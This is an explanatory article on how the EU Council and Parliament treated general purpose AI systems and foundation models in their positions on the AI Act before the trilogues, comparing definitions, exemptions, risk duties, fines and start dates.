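# Foundation Models in the EU AI Act: the Council and Parliament Positions before the Trilogues

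## How the Council and Parliament came to hold different positions

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Between those dates, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament, which both had to agree on the law, each wrote its own version. The versions differed on AI that has no single use, such as the large models behind chatbots.

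The Council adopted its text on 6 December 2022. It covered "general purpose AI systems", roughly those that their provider intends for generally applicable functions such as translation, and left the detailed duties for these systems to a later Commission act. Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023. It wrote duties into the law itself for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. It added further duties for generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images, audio or video.

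### How the EU makes a law

Nearly every EU law starts as a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, and the directly elected Parliament each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on a common text, which becomes law only if the Council and Parliament both adopt it. The Council and Parliament texts of the AI Act were opening positions for these talks and never had legal force.

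In the Council, the presidency, which rotates among the member states every six months, drafts the text. National officials discuss its drafts in a working party, the member states' ambassadors to the EU review the result, and ministers adopt it as a "general approach". Parliament assigns a proposal to one or more committees, where a rapporteur, the MEP in charge of the file, writes a draft report and other MEPs propose amendments. The committee votes first, followed by the full Parliament in plenary.

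Lawmakers can also leave details for the Commission to fill in later, through implementing or delegated acts. Implementing acts apply a law in detail, and they give national governments control while leaving Parliament little say. The Commission adopts them under the control of a committee of member states' representatives. Parliament can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but it cannot block it. Delegated acts supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a law, and either Parliament or the Council can veto them.

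### A law built on intended purpose

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and machinery. Before selling a system, a provider would check it against the legal requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the mark. Most AI would not have to go through this process. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *EU AI Act*, described the proposal as banning AI that poses an "unacceptable risk", placing limited transparency duties on low-risk systems, and applying most of its requirements to "high-risk" ones. Those requirements included data set quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity.

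A system's risk level depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use for which its provider offered it. A system counted as high-risk if it was a safety part of a regulated product, or if its intended purpose was listed in Annex III of the law, as credit scoring was. The Commission reasoned that credit scoring systems determine people's access to money and to services such as housing and electricity, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022) reprints this reasoning beside the amendments proposed by Benifei and Tudorache, Parliament's two rapporteurs.

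A firm that sells banks a program for scoring loan applicants is the provider of a high-risk AI system, because the program has a known purpose that is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The firm must check its data and document its work. A bank could also build its own tool for grading loan applications on a general language model, which the model's developer offers for any task involving text. Applicants would face the same danger of an unfair refusal, but the developer never intended the model for credit scoring or any other specific use, so it has no purpose to match against the list. The duties would fall on the bank, which did not choose the training data and may be unable to inspect it. The law could instead treat the model as high-risk because somebody might use it for credit scoring, but then its developer would carry the heaviest duties even if nearly all its customers used it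 only for help with e-mails.

### Three presidencies in the Council

The Council's successive drafts contain both of these solutions. Talks began under the Portuguese presidency in spring 2021, and the first wording on general purpose AI followed that November under the Slovenian presidency. The Slovenian presidency's progress report of 22 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021), described the difficulty from the developer's side: general purpose technology can end up in someone else's system while its original provider has little or no influence over whether that system complies.

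A week later, on 29 November, the presidency circulated a compromise text with the same title, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Its new Article 52a treated general purpose AI systems as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one would not in itself trigger any duty under the law. Whoever gave such a system a regulated purpose would count as the provider and take on the duties. *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, a commentary from the Brussels Privacy Hub, concluded that the draft excluded all general purpose systems from the law. That is right about their developers, but the duties still applied further down the supply chain.

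France reversed this approach on 13 May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), drafted by the French presidency, replaced Article 52a with three new articles, 4a to 4c. A general purpose AI system that could be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements directly. Providers were exempt if they ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions in good faith, as were small and medium-sized companies. The presidency said it wanted to divide responsibility more fairly among companies that build on one another's AI. Had ministers adopted the draft, the Council would have entered the trilogues supporting duties that applied directly under the Act, a position much closer to the one Parliament eventually took.

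The Czech presidency took over in July 2022 and opened with a debate on four unresolved issues, which did not include general purpose AI. The subject came up in the Council of the EU's third compromise text, the second written by the Czechs, dated 23 September and titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The presidency kept the French presidency's articles but removed their immediate effect. The Commission would first have to assess the likely impact and then adopt an implementing act specifying how the high-risk requirements should apply to general purpose AI systems. The stated reason was technical, to tailor the rules to the special character of these systems and to what was feasible.

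The final version went to ministers with a covering note of 25 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The note gave a more political reason for using an implementing act, which would let member states "keep the final say on how the requirements will be applied".

By then the substance of the Council's text had been stable for two months. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported on 15 November that the presidency had sent out its final compromise. On 18 November the ambassadors unanimously agreed to pass it to ministers "without any changes". OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made large language models famous, on 30 November. Ministers unanimously adopted the general approach six days later, as a later presidency recalled in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of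 the Council* (2023).

The Council very likely adopted the 25 November text unchanged. In the covering note, it was invited to confirm a general approach on the annexed text, and the passage on general purpose AI in its press release of 6 December (*Council of EU*, 2022) matches the note almost word for word.

### Parliament before and after ChatGPT

Parliament gave the file jointly to two committees, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties. The first appointed Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, as rapporteur, and the second appointed Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Their draft report of 20 April 2022 contained no amendments on general purpose AI, as Open Future's *IMCO-LIBE draft report* notes.

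In their explanatory statement, the rapporteurs Benifei and Tudorache insisted that the law should not exclude any type of AI in advance, and they gave general purpose AI as an example. The Council's latest text at the time was the Slovenian draft, which more or less exempted developers of general purpose AI. The French reversal came three weeks later. The rapporteurs also wanted to let a provider share its duties with users by agreement if it could not fulfil them for objective reasons.

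The same draft report came out seven months before ChatGPT, but many people later mistook one of its proposals for a response to ChatGPT. The rapporteurs wanted to add to the high-risk list any system meant to generate, from limited human input, complex text such as news articles, novels and scientific papers that would falsely appear to be human-written and authentic. They were worried about deception, and they put these "AI authors" in the same new category as deepfakes of real people.

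The idea returned in a compromise that the rapporteurs circulated on 6 February 2023. *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*, a PYMNTS article relaying a Euractiv report, presented it as a new category to cover systems like ChatGPT. The entry had already appeared in April 2022, when it could be read as one more item on a list of uses. After ChatGPT, it could have subjected a mass-market chatbot to the full high-risk regime, however people used it.

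The committees had planned to vote on 26 April 2023 but postponed it. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributes the delay to MEPs reconsidering the report because of these new systems. On 26 April, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the rapporteurs had deleted the entry, so that general purpose AI would not be high-risk as such. MEPs instead chose separate duties for foundation models, outside the high-risk category.

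The two committees approved this version on 11 May by 84 votes to seven, with 12 abstentions. MEPs had tabled more than 3,000 amendments, according to Euronews (2023). The plenary approved the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The plenary made no further changes to the committees' text, as Table.Media reported in *AI Act* (2023).

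The first trilogue took place the same day, immediately after the vote, while Sweden held the Council presidency. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) gave 18 July as the date of the next round, when Spain would hold the presidency.

### How much ChatGPT explains

A simple explanation for the different positions is that the Council finished before ChatGPT and Parliament after it, so Parliament regulated what the Council had not foreseen. Sarah Cameron and Luke Scanlon, two lawyers at Pinsent Masons, gave a similar explanation when the trilogues opened, attributing the gap largely to late amendments by MEPs in response to fast-moving technology. This explanation fits Parliament well. In April 2022 its rapporteurs proposed no duties for the developers of general models. Thirteen months later, after a delay that contemporaries attributed to ChatGPT and similar systems, the rapporteurs'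 committees voted for a set of such duties.

Ignorance of the technology can't account for the Council's position. The Slovenian presidency was already writing about "generative AI systems" in November 2021, in the recital (an explanatory paragraph ahead of the articles) on what counts as AI. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows that the presidency's examples of general purpose functions included question answering and the generation of audio and video. Six months later the Council was considering directly binding duties, but it dropped them in September 2022, when no chatbot was putting it under pressure to act. Governments' wish to keep the final say explains that choice at least in part, and the ambassadors put that wish in writing. It was probably also easier for 27 governments to agree to postpone a hard question than to answer it, although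 nobody in the Council gave that as a reason.

Parliament, by contrast, had an interest in writing the duties into the law. Implementing acts would have left MEPs with almost no influence over the rules for general purpose AI, and putting the duties in the law was the surest way to keep that influence. This motive is an inference from the procedure, and the rapporteurs did not mention it in their draft report. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because Parliament had the same interest in April 2022, when it led to no duties for general purpose AI. ChatGPT seems to have determined what MEPs wanted to regulate, but the argument over who should write the detailed rules, and when, would probably have arisen without it.

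Ministers could in theory have reopened the chapter on 6 December 2022, but six days was very little time to undo a unanimous agreement. They also had no pressing need to, because a general approach is only a negotiating mandate and a presidency can ask the ambassadors for a new one. By October 2023 the presidency was preparing to ask for a new mandate on foundation models, as the Council of the EU note it sent to the ambassadors that month shows.

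## What each text covered: general purpose systems or foundation models

The Council and Parliament both wanted to regulate companies whose AI ends up in other firms' products, but they used different criteria. The Council looked at what the provider intended a system to do, while Parliament looked at how the developer had trained and designed a model and how widely others could adapt it.

A model is the product of training. Parliament's recital 6a calls it a "mathematical construct" that generates an output from input data. A system is what people use, and it contains a model along with other software, such as an interface and filters. For example, a customer-service chatbot, a translation tool and a program for summarising contracts could be three systems built on the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.

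### The definitions

Article 3(1b) of the Council of the EU's text defines a general purpose AI system as one that its provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions". The examples are image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. Such a system may be used in many contexts and built into many other systems, a point repeated in recital 12c. The definition does not depend on size, training data or ability, so it covers a small translation program offered for general translation as well as the largest language model.

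The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 (European Parliament, 2024) defined a foundation model in Article 3(1c) as one trained "on broad data at scale", designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". According to recital 60e, a foundation model may handle one or more kinds of data and can perform some tasks it was not specifically trained for. Recital 60g excludes pre-trained models with a narrower set of applications, such as "simple multi-purpose AI systems", because they are easier to interpret and therefore more predictable.

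Parliament also defined "general purpose AI system", in Article 3(1d), but gave the term almost the opposite meaning. The Council's definition covered systems that the provider intended to perform general functions, while Parliament's covered systems that people could use for applications the developer had not specifically designed them for. Parliament's definition had little effect because the new duties in Article 28b applied only to foundation models.

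The contrast between system and model is less sharp than the labels suggest. The Council text also covered bare models, by treating them as systems. Its Article 4a(2) applied the duties even where a provider sold only a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) to the customer. Parliament's text kept an element of intention, since "designed for" refers to the developer's aim. But the two tests would have required different evidence. An authority applying the Council's test would presumably have read the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation, because the Council text defined a system's intended purpose by reference to them. Under Parliament's test, it would have had to examine the training data and the range of things the model could do.

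Neither definition contained a number. Parliament defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources above "a very high threshold", but it set no figure and did not use the term in its definition of a foundation model. The developer of a mid-sized model would have had to judge whether its data were broad enough for the model to qualify.

### What brought the duties into play

Article 4b of the Council text applied the high-risk requirements to any general purpose AI system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one, once the Commission had adapted those requirements in an implementing act. A language model could therefore be covered if banks or employers could use it in these ways, even if its developer had not sold it to any of them. Where the requirements refer to a system's intended purpose, Article 4b(6) substituted its possible high-risk uses.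 Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared fitting such systems into the Act to putting a square peg into a round hole.

A general purpose system that could not serve any high-risk use did not have to meet the high-risk requirements, but the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules still applied to it. The Council of the EU clarified in its draft of 19 October 2022 that the provider of such a system could also join regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test programmes, and sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. The same draft made providers of general purpose systems liable to fines, a provision the previous version had left out by mistake.

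The Parliament text applied its duties to every foundation model that reached the market, whether or not anyone could use the model for hiring or lending. Article 28b(1) required the provider to comply before making the model available, whether it sold the model separately, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence.

### The exemption in Article 4c

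A provider could escape Article 4b by ruling out high-risk uses. Article 4c set out how this worked:

1. The provider had to exclude all high-risk uses explicitly, in the instructions for use or in other information supplied with the system.
2. It had to do so in good faith. The exclusion did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".
3. If the provider detected misuse or heard of it, it had to take all necessary and proportionate measures to prevent more of it, with regard to the scale of the misuse and the seriousness of the risks.

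Suppose a developer's terms forbid credit scoring and every other use on the high-risk list, but a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on the model anyway. Under Article 23a, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of that role. The developer has no duties under Article 4b, as long as it had no good reason to expect the misuse. Once the developer learns of the misuse, it must act, for instance by closing the bank's account.

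The steps do not fit together well. A developer that has just caught one customer breaking the rules has reason to think others may do the same, so on a literal reading it would lose the exemption just as its duty to act begins. For a model with thousands of customers, some misuse is almost certain, so the exemption would hardly ever apply. On a lenient reading, a developer could shed its duties by adding a paragraph to its terms of use, because Article 4c did not require anyone to approve an exclusion in advance. The duties would then fall on customers who know much less about the model. How much of a loophole the article created depended on how strictly authorities would read "sufficient reasons".

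In a white paper it gave EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI objected to the misuse condition in the French presidency's June draft. It believed it would qualify for the exemption because it reviewed what customers built with its models and would not, for example, support using GPT-3 to decide who is eligible for a job. But it argued that the condition would reward providers for ignoring possible misuse, since a company that studied how people might abuse its system would acquire "sufficient reasons" to expect abuse and lose the exemption.

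OpenAI proposed replacing the condition with a requirement that providers periodically assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Providers would still have had to exclude high-risk uses. The point about incentives is good, and the proposal would have fixed the problem. But it would also have let a provider stay exempt while knowing that misuse continued, as long as its countermeasures were reasonable. The Council kept the condition word for word.

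OpenAI's belief that it would qualify is doubtful. The white paper describes extra scrutiny for "high stakes applications" in fields such as law, medicine and finance, which is less than a ban. The June draft, as OpenAI quoted it, required a provider to exclude "any" high-risk uses, which might just have been read as "some", but the final Council text requires a provider to exclude "all" of them.

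The white paper later drew criticism as lobbying. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU to avoid that its AI powered tools be considered high risk* relays a TIME magazine report that OpenAI repeatedly urged officials in 2022 not to treat its general purpose systems as high-risk, a position that Microsoft and Google also took. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its overview.

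### Industry's wider case against coverage

Other companies wanted general purpose AI left out of the Act altogether. On 27 September 2022 ten industry associations led by BSA (2022), a trade group for business software companies, urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals, arguing that covering such AI would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk products. *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison, 2022) quoted a BSA representative that day who wanted a clearer division of duties between developers and the companies that deploy their AI. About 15 associations made a similar appeal during the trilogues (Agence Europe, *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*, 2023).

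The United States government gave a more specific reason in October 2022. According to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), it warned that developers may know little about how and where others use their systems, which would make the Act's risk-management duties very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. The best reply, in Parliament's recital 60g, is that downstream companies have no control over how the developer built the model, which leaves them in a weak position. Both points are true, and together they favour making the developer responsible for training and design and the downstream company responsible for use. The American objection therefore counts more heavily against the Council text than against Article 28b, because the Council text applied requirements written for particular uses to developers who might not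 know the use.

### Open-source developers and small firms

The Council's definition covered general purpose systems however their providers released them, "including as open source software". Open-source developers could use the exemption in Article 4c, but would have found it harder to keep, because they usually cannot see who is using a model that people have downloaded and cannot take the copies back. OpenAI, by contrast, could watch for misuse of GPT-3 because customers reached it only through an API, a connection to a model running on the provider's own computers.

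Article 2(5e) of Parliament's text exempted free and open-source AI components from the Act unless a provider put them on the market as part of a high-risk system or a system subject to the Act's bans or transparency rules. The article's last sentence excluded foundation models from this exemption. Under Article 28b(1), providers of foundation models had the same duties whether or not they released them under an open licence.

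Recital 12b provided that making open-source components available on open repositories should not count as placing them on the market. The duties in Article 28b began only when a provider made a model available on the market or put it into service, so a university that posted a foundation model online for free could have argued that the article never applied to it. The recital treated some free releases as commercial, for instance when the developer charged for technical support or earned money from other services on the same platform. Recitals cannot override articles, but they can guide how courts read them. The most workable reading is probably that Article 28b covered open models only if they were released as part of a business.

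Article 55a(3) of the Council's text fully exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b if they had no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. The EU's standard definition covers companies with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A partner enterprise is, roughly, another company with a stake of at least a quarter, with exceptions for investors such as venture capital funds. Because the exemption depended on the size of the company, a firm with fifty employees could have released a model that millions of people used without having any obligations under Article 4b.

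Parliament's Article 28b had no exemption for small firms, whereas the Council's text relieved small model developers of obligations. Parliament instead protected small companies that built on other companies' models. Under Article 28a, a small firm or start-up would not be bound by unfair contract terms that a larger supplier imposed on it for components of a high-risk system, such as terms that passed the supplier's fines on to the customer.

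### Information for downstream providers

Article 4b(5) of the Council text required providers of general purpose systems to cooperate with companies that used these systems in high-risk ones and to give them the information they needed to comply, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission could specify this information in a further implementing act, but unlike the rest of the regime, the duty did not depend on one. However, the exemptions for small firms and for providers that excluded high-risk uses covered all of Article 4b, including this duty, so the bank in the earlier example would have had no right to the developer's help.

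Parliament's Article 28b(2)(e) required the provider of a foundation model, in every case, to write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions so that downstream providers could comply with the Act. Article 28(2) also entitled a company that integrated the model directly into a high-risk system to the technical access or other assistance it needed to comply. For models offered through an API, recital 60f extended this cooperation for as long as the service ran, unless the developer handed over the model with extensive information about its data and development, or restricted the service so that customers could comply without further support.

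### Four cases under both texts

The table applies both texts to four products. It assumes that the Council's implementing act is in force.

| Case | Council text | Parliament text |
|---|---|---|
| A language model sold through an API whose terms ban high-risk use | General purpose system. Exempt under Article 4c if the ban is in good faith and the provider has no sufficient reason to expect misuse | Foundation model. Article 28b applies in full, and the ban makes no difference |
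| An open-weight image generator (anyone can download the trained model) from a small firm | General purpose system. Exempt under Article 55a if the firm has no partner or linked enterprises | Probably a foundation model. Article 28b applies despite the firm's size and the licence, with a possible way out under recital 12b |
| A speech-recognition product sold for many settings | General purpose system. Article 4b applies if the product may serve a high-risk use, unless the provider is exempt | Probably not a foundation model, so Article 28b does not apply |
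| A firm that fine-tunes another company's model into a chatbot | The original developer keeps its duties. The firm has its own under Article 4b if the chatbot is itself general purpose and may serve a high-risk use | Article 28b applies to the original developer. The firm has the extra duties for generative AI, and possibly the rest of Article 28b |

The Council text reached further than Parliament's on speech recognition. The Council listed speech recognition as an example of a general function, and a speech recognition product could form part of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses asylum applications from recorded interviews. Parliament would most likely have considered the product too narrow to be a foundation model. Parliament's Article 28b could still have applied if the vendor had built the product on its own broadly trained, adaptable model, because the article also covered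 models embedded in products.

The image generator is less clearly a foundation model than the language model is, because it produces only one kind of output. Under Recital 60e, however, a foundation model can be limited to one kind of data, and Article 28b(4) lists images among the outputs of generative AI built on foundation models.

Neither text specified how much fine-tuning turns somebody else's model into a new one. Under the Council text, the chatbot would be a general purpose system in its own right if the firm offered it as a general assistant, but not if it only answered questions about train tickets. Parliament's text gave companies that "specialise a foundation model into a generative AI system" further duties "in addition", but did not make clear whether they also had the basic ones. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats fine-tuners as a separate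 group when he divides up the duties in the final Act.

### How the final Act came to define both

By late 2023 the Spanish presidency was trying to combine the two approaches. In a note to the ambassadors dated 28 November, the Council of the EU observed that the approaches dealt with different parts of the supply chain but seemed to address the same concerns. The compromise kept both categories and linked them. A "general-purpose AI model" was one able to perform a wide range of distinctive tasks competently, regardless of how its provider released it. A "general-purpose AI system" was a system based on an AI model and able to serve a variety of purposes. Neither definition depended any longer on what the provider intended.

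The note also tightened the exemption for providers that excluded high-risk uses. They would have had to tell deployers about the limits and block such uses technically, for example by making the system refuse certain prompts. A ban in the terms of use alone would no longer have been enough.

The final Act uses almost the same definitions. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and fits into a variety of downstream systems. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on such a model and able to serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. According to Recital 97, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Recital 98 adds a figure that both earlier texts lacked, stating that models with at least a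 billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as significantly general.

The final Act is more generous to developers of open-source models than either position. Article 53(2) exempts them from keeping technical documentation and informing downstream providers if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes its parameters and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a narrower group of high-impact models described in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024). The Act also dropped the Council's blanket exemption for small firms.

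Article 25(2) of the final Act keeps a small part of Article 4c. When a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give that company information and assistance, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception applies only to systems, so the developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot use it to avoid the Act's duties for the model.

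## Managing risk: rules to be written later or duties in the law itself

Both texts required developers of general models to manage risk. The Council left the details to later implementing acts, while Parliament wrote seven duties into the law itself, in very general terms.

### The Council's route through implementing acts

The high-risk requirements are in Title III, Chapter 2 of the Act. In the Council of the EU's text they cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 4b extended them to general purpose AI systems in three steps:

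1. The Act enters into force, but general purpose systems do not yet have to meet these requirements.
2. Within 18 months the Commission adopts implementing acts that "specify and adapt" the requirements, taking account of technical feasibility, the AI supply chain and changes in the market.
3. Once the implementing acts apply, general purpose systems that may serve a high-risk use must meet the adapted requirements, and their providers take on the duties listed in Article 4b(2).

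The Council chose this route so that member states would keep the final say. Article 4b set no fallback in case the Commission missed its deadline, so any delay to the implementing acts would also have delayed the requirements that depended on them.

The duties in Article 4b(2) were more concrete. A provider had to put its name and contact details on the system, assess whether it met the requirements, register it, affix the CE mark and correct any breach. The provider also had to sign a declaration of conformity, monitor the system after release and prove compliance if an authority asked. Providers outside the EU needed a representative inside it. Article 4b(4) required all providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years.

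Article 4b(2) leaves out of its list the quality management duty in Article 16(b), which required providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for design, testing and data handling. The omission looks deliberate, because Article 4b(3) also drops the part of the conformity assessment in which a provider checks its quality management system. The list also leaves out the duty to report serious incidents.

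The conformity assessment was a self-assessment. The provider checked that its documentation met the requirements and that its development process matched the documentation, and no outside body had to confirm the result.

Article 4b(6) was the hardest part to apply because it defined "intended purpose" as a system's possible high-risk uses. The maker of a credit-scoring program has to identify the risks of scoring loan applicants and use data that represent those applicants. The developer of a language model would have had to do the same for credit, hiring, exam marking, asylum decisions and every other listed use the model could serve. Taken literally, this would have required one set of training data to represent borrowers, job applicants, pupils and asylum seekers. The implementing acts could have made this workable, but Article 4b did not specify how.

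### Parliament's seven duties

Article 28b(2) of the European Parliament's text required the provider of a foundation model to:

- (a) identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain;
- (b) use only datasets under appropriate data governance, which includes checking whether the sources are suitable and looking for bias;
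- (c) achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's lifecycle;
- (d) apply standards for reducing energy use and waste, and make it possible to measure the model's consumption;
- (e) write technical documentation and instructions for downstream providers;
- (f) set up a quality management system;
- (g) register the model in an EU database.

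Article 28b(3) required providers to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years.

Some of these duties were vague. In AI safety research, "corrigibility" means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down, but Parliament did not define the word or say what level was appropriate. A duty that applies "throughout its lifecycle" is hard to meet for an open model, because the developer cannot update copies that others have downloaded. Parliament acknowledged some of the uncertainty by letting providers "experiment" with their quality management and by delaying the duty to reduce energy use until the relevant standards existed.

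The registration duty was more specific. Providers had to describe their data sources, the computing power and training time they used, the model's benchmark results and its foreseeable risks. For any risk left unmitigated, they had to explain why they could not mitigate it. The Council's list also included registration, but Parliament wrote a separate form for foundation models.

None of the seven duties depended on the size of the model. Parliament singled out "large training runs" only for monitoring, and their developers would have had no extra duties under Article 28b. Its proposed AI Office would issue guidelines on which runs counted as large, record known cases and report on them each year.

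Parliament didn't require outside audits either. According to Recital 60h, expertise in assessing the conformity of foundation models was lacking and methods for third-party auditing were still under development. Providers were to rely on internal assessments, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behavior from a model. Article 28b lists the use of independent experts as one appropriate method but doesn't require it.

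### Two risks under both texts

Suppose a language model tends to rate women's job applications lower than men's. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the Council text would have required the model's developer to address this risk, using data that represented job applicants as far as the implementing act required. Parliament's Article 28b would have required the developer to look for bias in general, and the company that built a hiring tool on the model would have had to meet the detailed requirements for high-risk systems.

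The same model might also be good at writing fraudulent e-mails and false news about elections. Neither activity was a high-risk use under the Council text, so Article 4b did not require the developer to assess it. Parliament's first duty covered both, as foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Parliament's text was therefore better suited to dangers from a model's general abilities, though the Council's was potentially stricter on known uses such as hiring.

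Parliament set no explicit limit on the risks that could remain. A provider had to document them, but an authority trying to keep a dangerous model off the market would have had to argue that the model's level of safety was not "appropriate". The Council text required remaining risks to be "judged acceptable" but did not specify who would judge them. In a self-assessment, the provider would have done so first.

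### Supervisors, fines and start dates

The table compares the two texts with the final Act's rules for general-purpose AI models.

| | Council text | Parliament text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | National market surveillance authorities | National supervisory authorities, with monitoring by an independent AI Office | The Commission, through an AI Office inside it |
| Maximum fine for a company | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
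| Start, counted from entry into force | 36 months | 24 months | 12 months for the duties, 24 for fines |

Parliament's AI Office would have been an EU body with its own legal personality. Under Article 56b, it would have held regular talks with foundation model developers about their compliance, coordinated joint investigations and mediated between national authorities. Fines would have remained a national matter. Parliament seems to have thought this might not be enough, because its text would have required the Commission to review, within two years of the Act's application, whether the office needed stronger enforcement powers.

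The Council's maximum fine was twice Parliament's, even though its duties were less certain to take effect. The final Act's figures are exactly halfway between the two.

Parliament kept the Commission's proposed start date of 24 months after entry into force. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so Parliament's duties would have started in August 2026 and the Council's in August 2027 at the earliest. The final Act's duties for models started in August 2025, sooner than under either position.

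### How developers measured up in 2023

The day after Parliament's vote, four Stanford researchers published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which scored how closely ten providers, each judged on one flagship model, already met Parliament's text. They used the 12 of Parliament's 22 requirements that they could assess from public information, according to WinBuzzer's *Most AI Models Don´t Meet EU AI Act AI Regulation Standards* (2023). Each requirement was worth up to four points, for a maximum of 48.

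Tech Brew (2023) reported that the open model BLOOM scored highest, with 36 points, ahead of Google's PaLM 2 with 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 with 25 and Meta's LLaMA with 21. Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous scored lowest, each below 10, according to Techzine's *Research*. Open models did better on transparency and closed ones on risk mitigation. Klyman told Axios, in *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), that providers often did not disclose whether their risk mitigation worked, so outsiders could not tell how risky some models were.

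A low score could therefore mean that a company had done little about risk or had published little about what it did. The study shows how much the registration and documentation duties would have changed, but not which models were safe. The researchers also took a side in the debate, arguing that enforcing the Act would do good. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) describes how their centre engaged with EU legislators in the following months.

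The researchers note on their page that these scores are now out of date. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, produced partly by the same people, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition used new questions and covered additional companies, so the fall does not only reflect changes in companies' behaviour. But companies were still most secretive about matters that Parliament's registration form would have covered, such as training data and computing power.

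### Objections to both approaches

The legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that providers could not comply with the Council's approach, because a large model has too many potential uses for any provider to analyse the risks of them all. They wanted the high-risk duties to apply to specific high-risk applications instead.

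The Council text partly addressed this problem. Article 9 covered only foreseeable risks that were "most likely to occur" and that a provider could reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The implementing acts could have narrowed the task further, and a provider could have avoided it entirely by excluding high-risk uses under Article 4c. Even so, a conscientious provider that allowed such uses would have faced a very long list of risks. The scholars' alternative also has a problem, noted in Parliament's recital 60g, which is that downstream companies lack control.

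Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, objected to the use of implementing acts. Its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), published eight days after ministers adopted the text, called it inappropriate to leave such a central question to the EU's administration, given the possible consequences for companies. In its covering note, the Council said that the Commission would first consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment. But Article 4b contained neither commitment, and Bitkom proposed adding both.

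Bitkom was right that the Council had postponed the most important decision. But Bitkom also opposed Parliament's solution, because it did not want the Act to cover general purpose AI at all. It preferred contracts that would assign each requirement to whichever company could best control the risk.

On 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, criticised Parliament's text in an open letter. They warned that the text would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use, and that the costs and liability risks would drive innovative companies out of Europe. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body. Bitkom had rejected a similar kind of delegation six months earlier.

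Article 28b was already closer to broad principles than the letter suggested. It required "appropriate" measures and left much of the method to technical standards and the state of the art. The complaint about cost was stronger, because a start-up with a modest foundation model would have had the same seven duties as Google. The negotiators later addressed this complaint by reserving the heaviest duties for the most capable models.

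### From self-regulation to a tier for systemic risk

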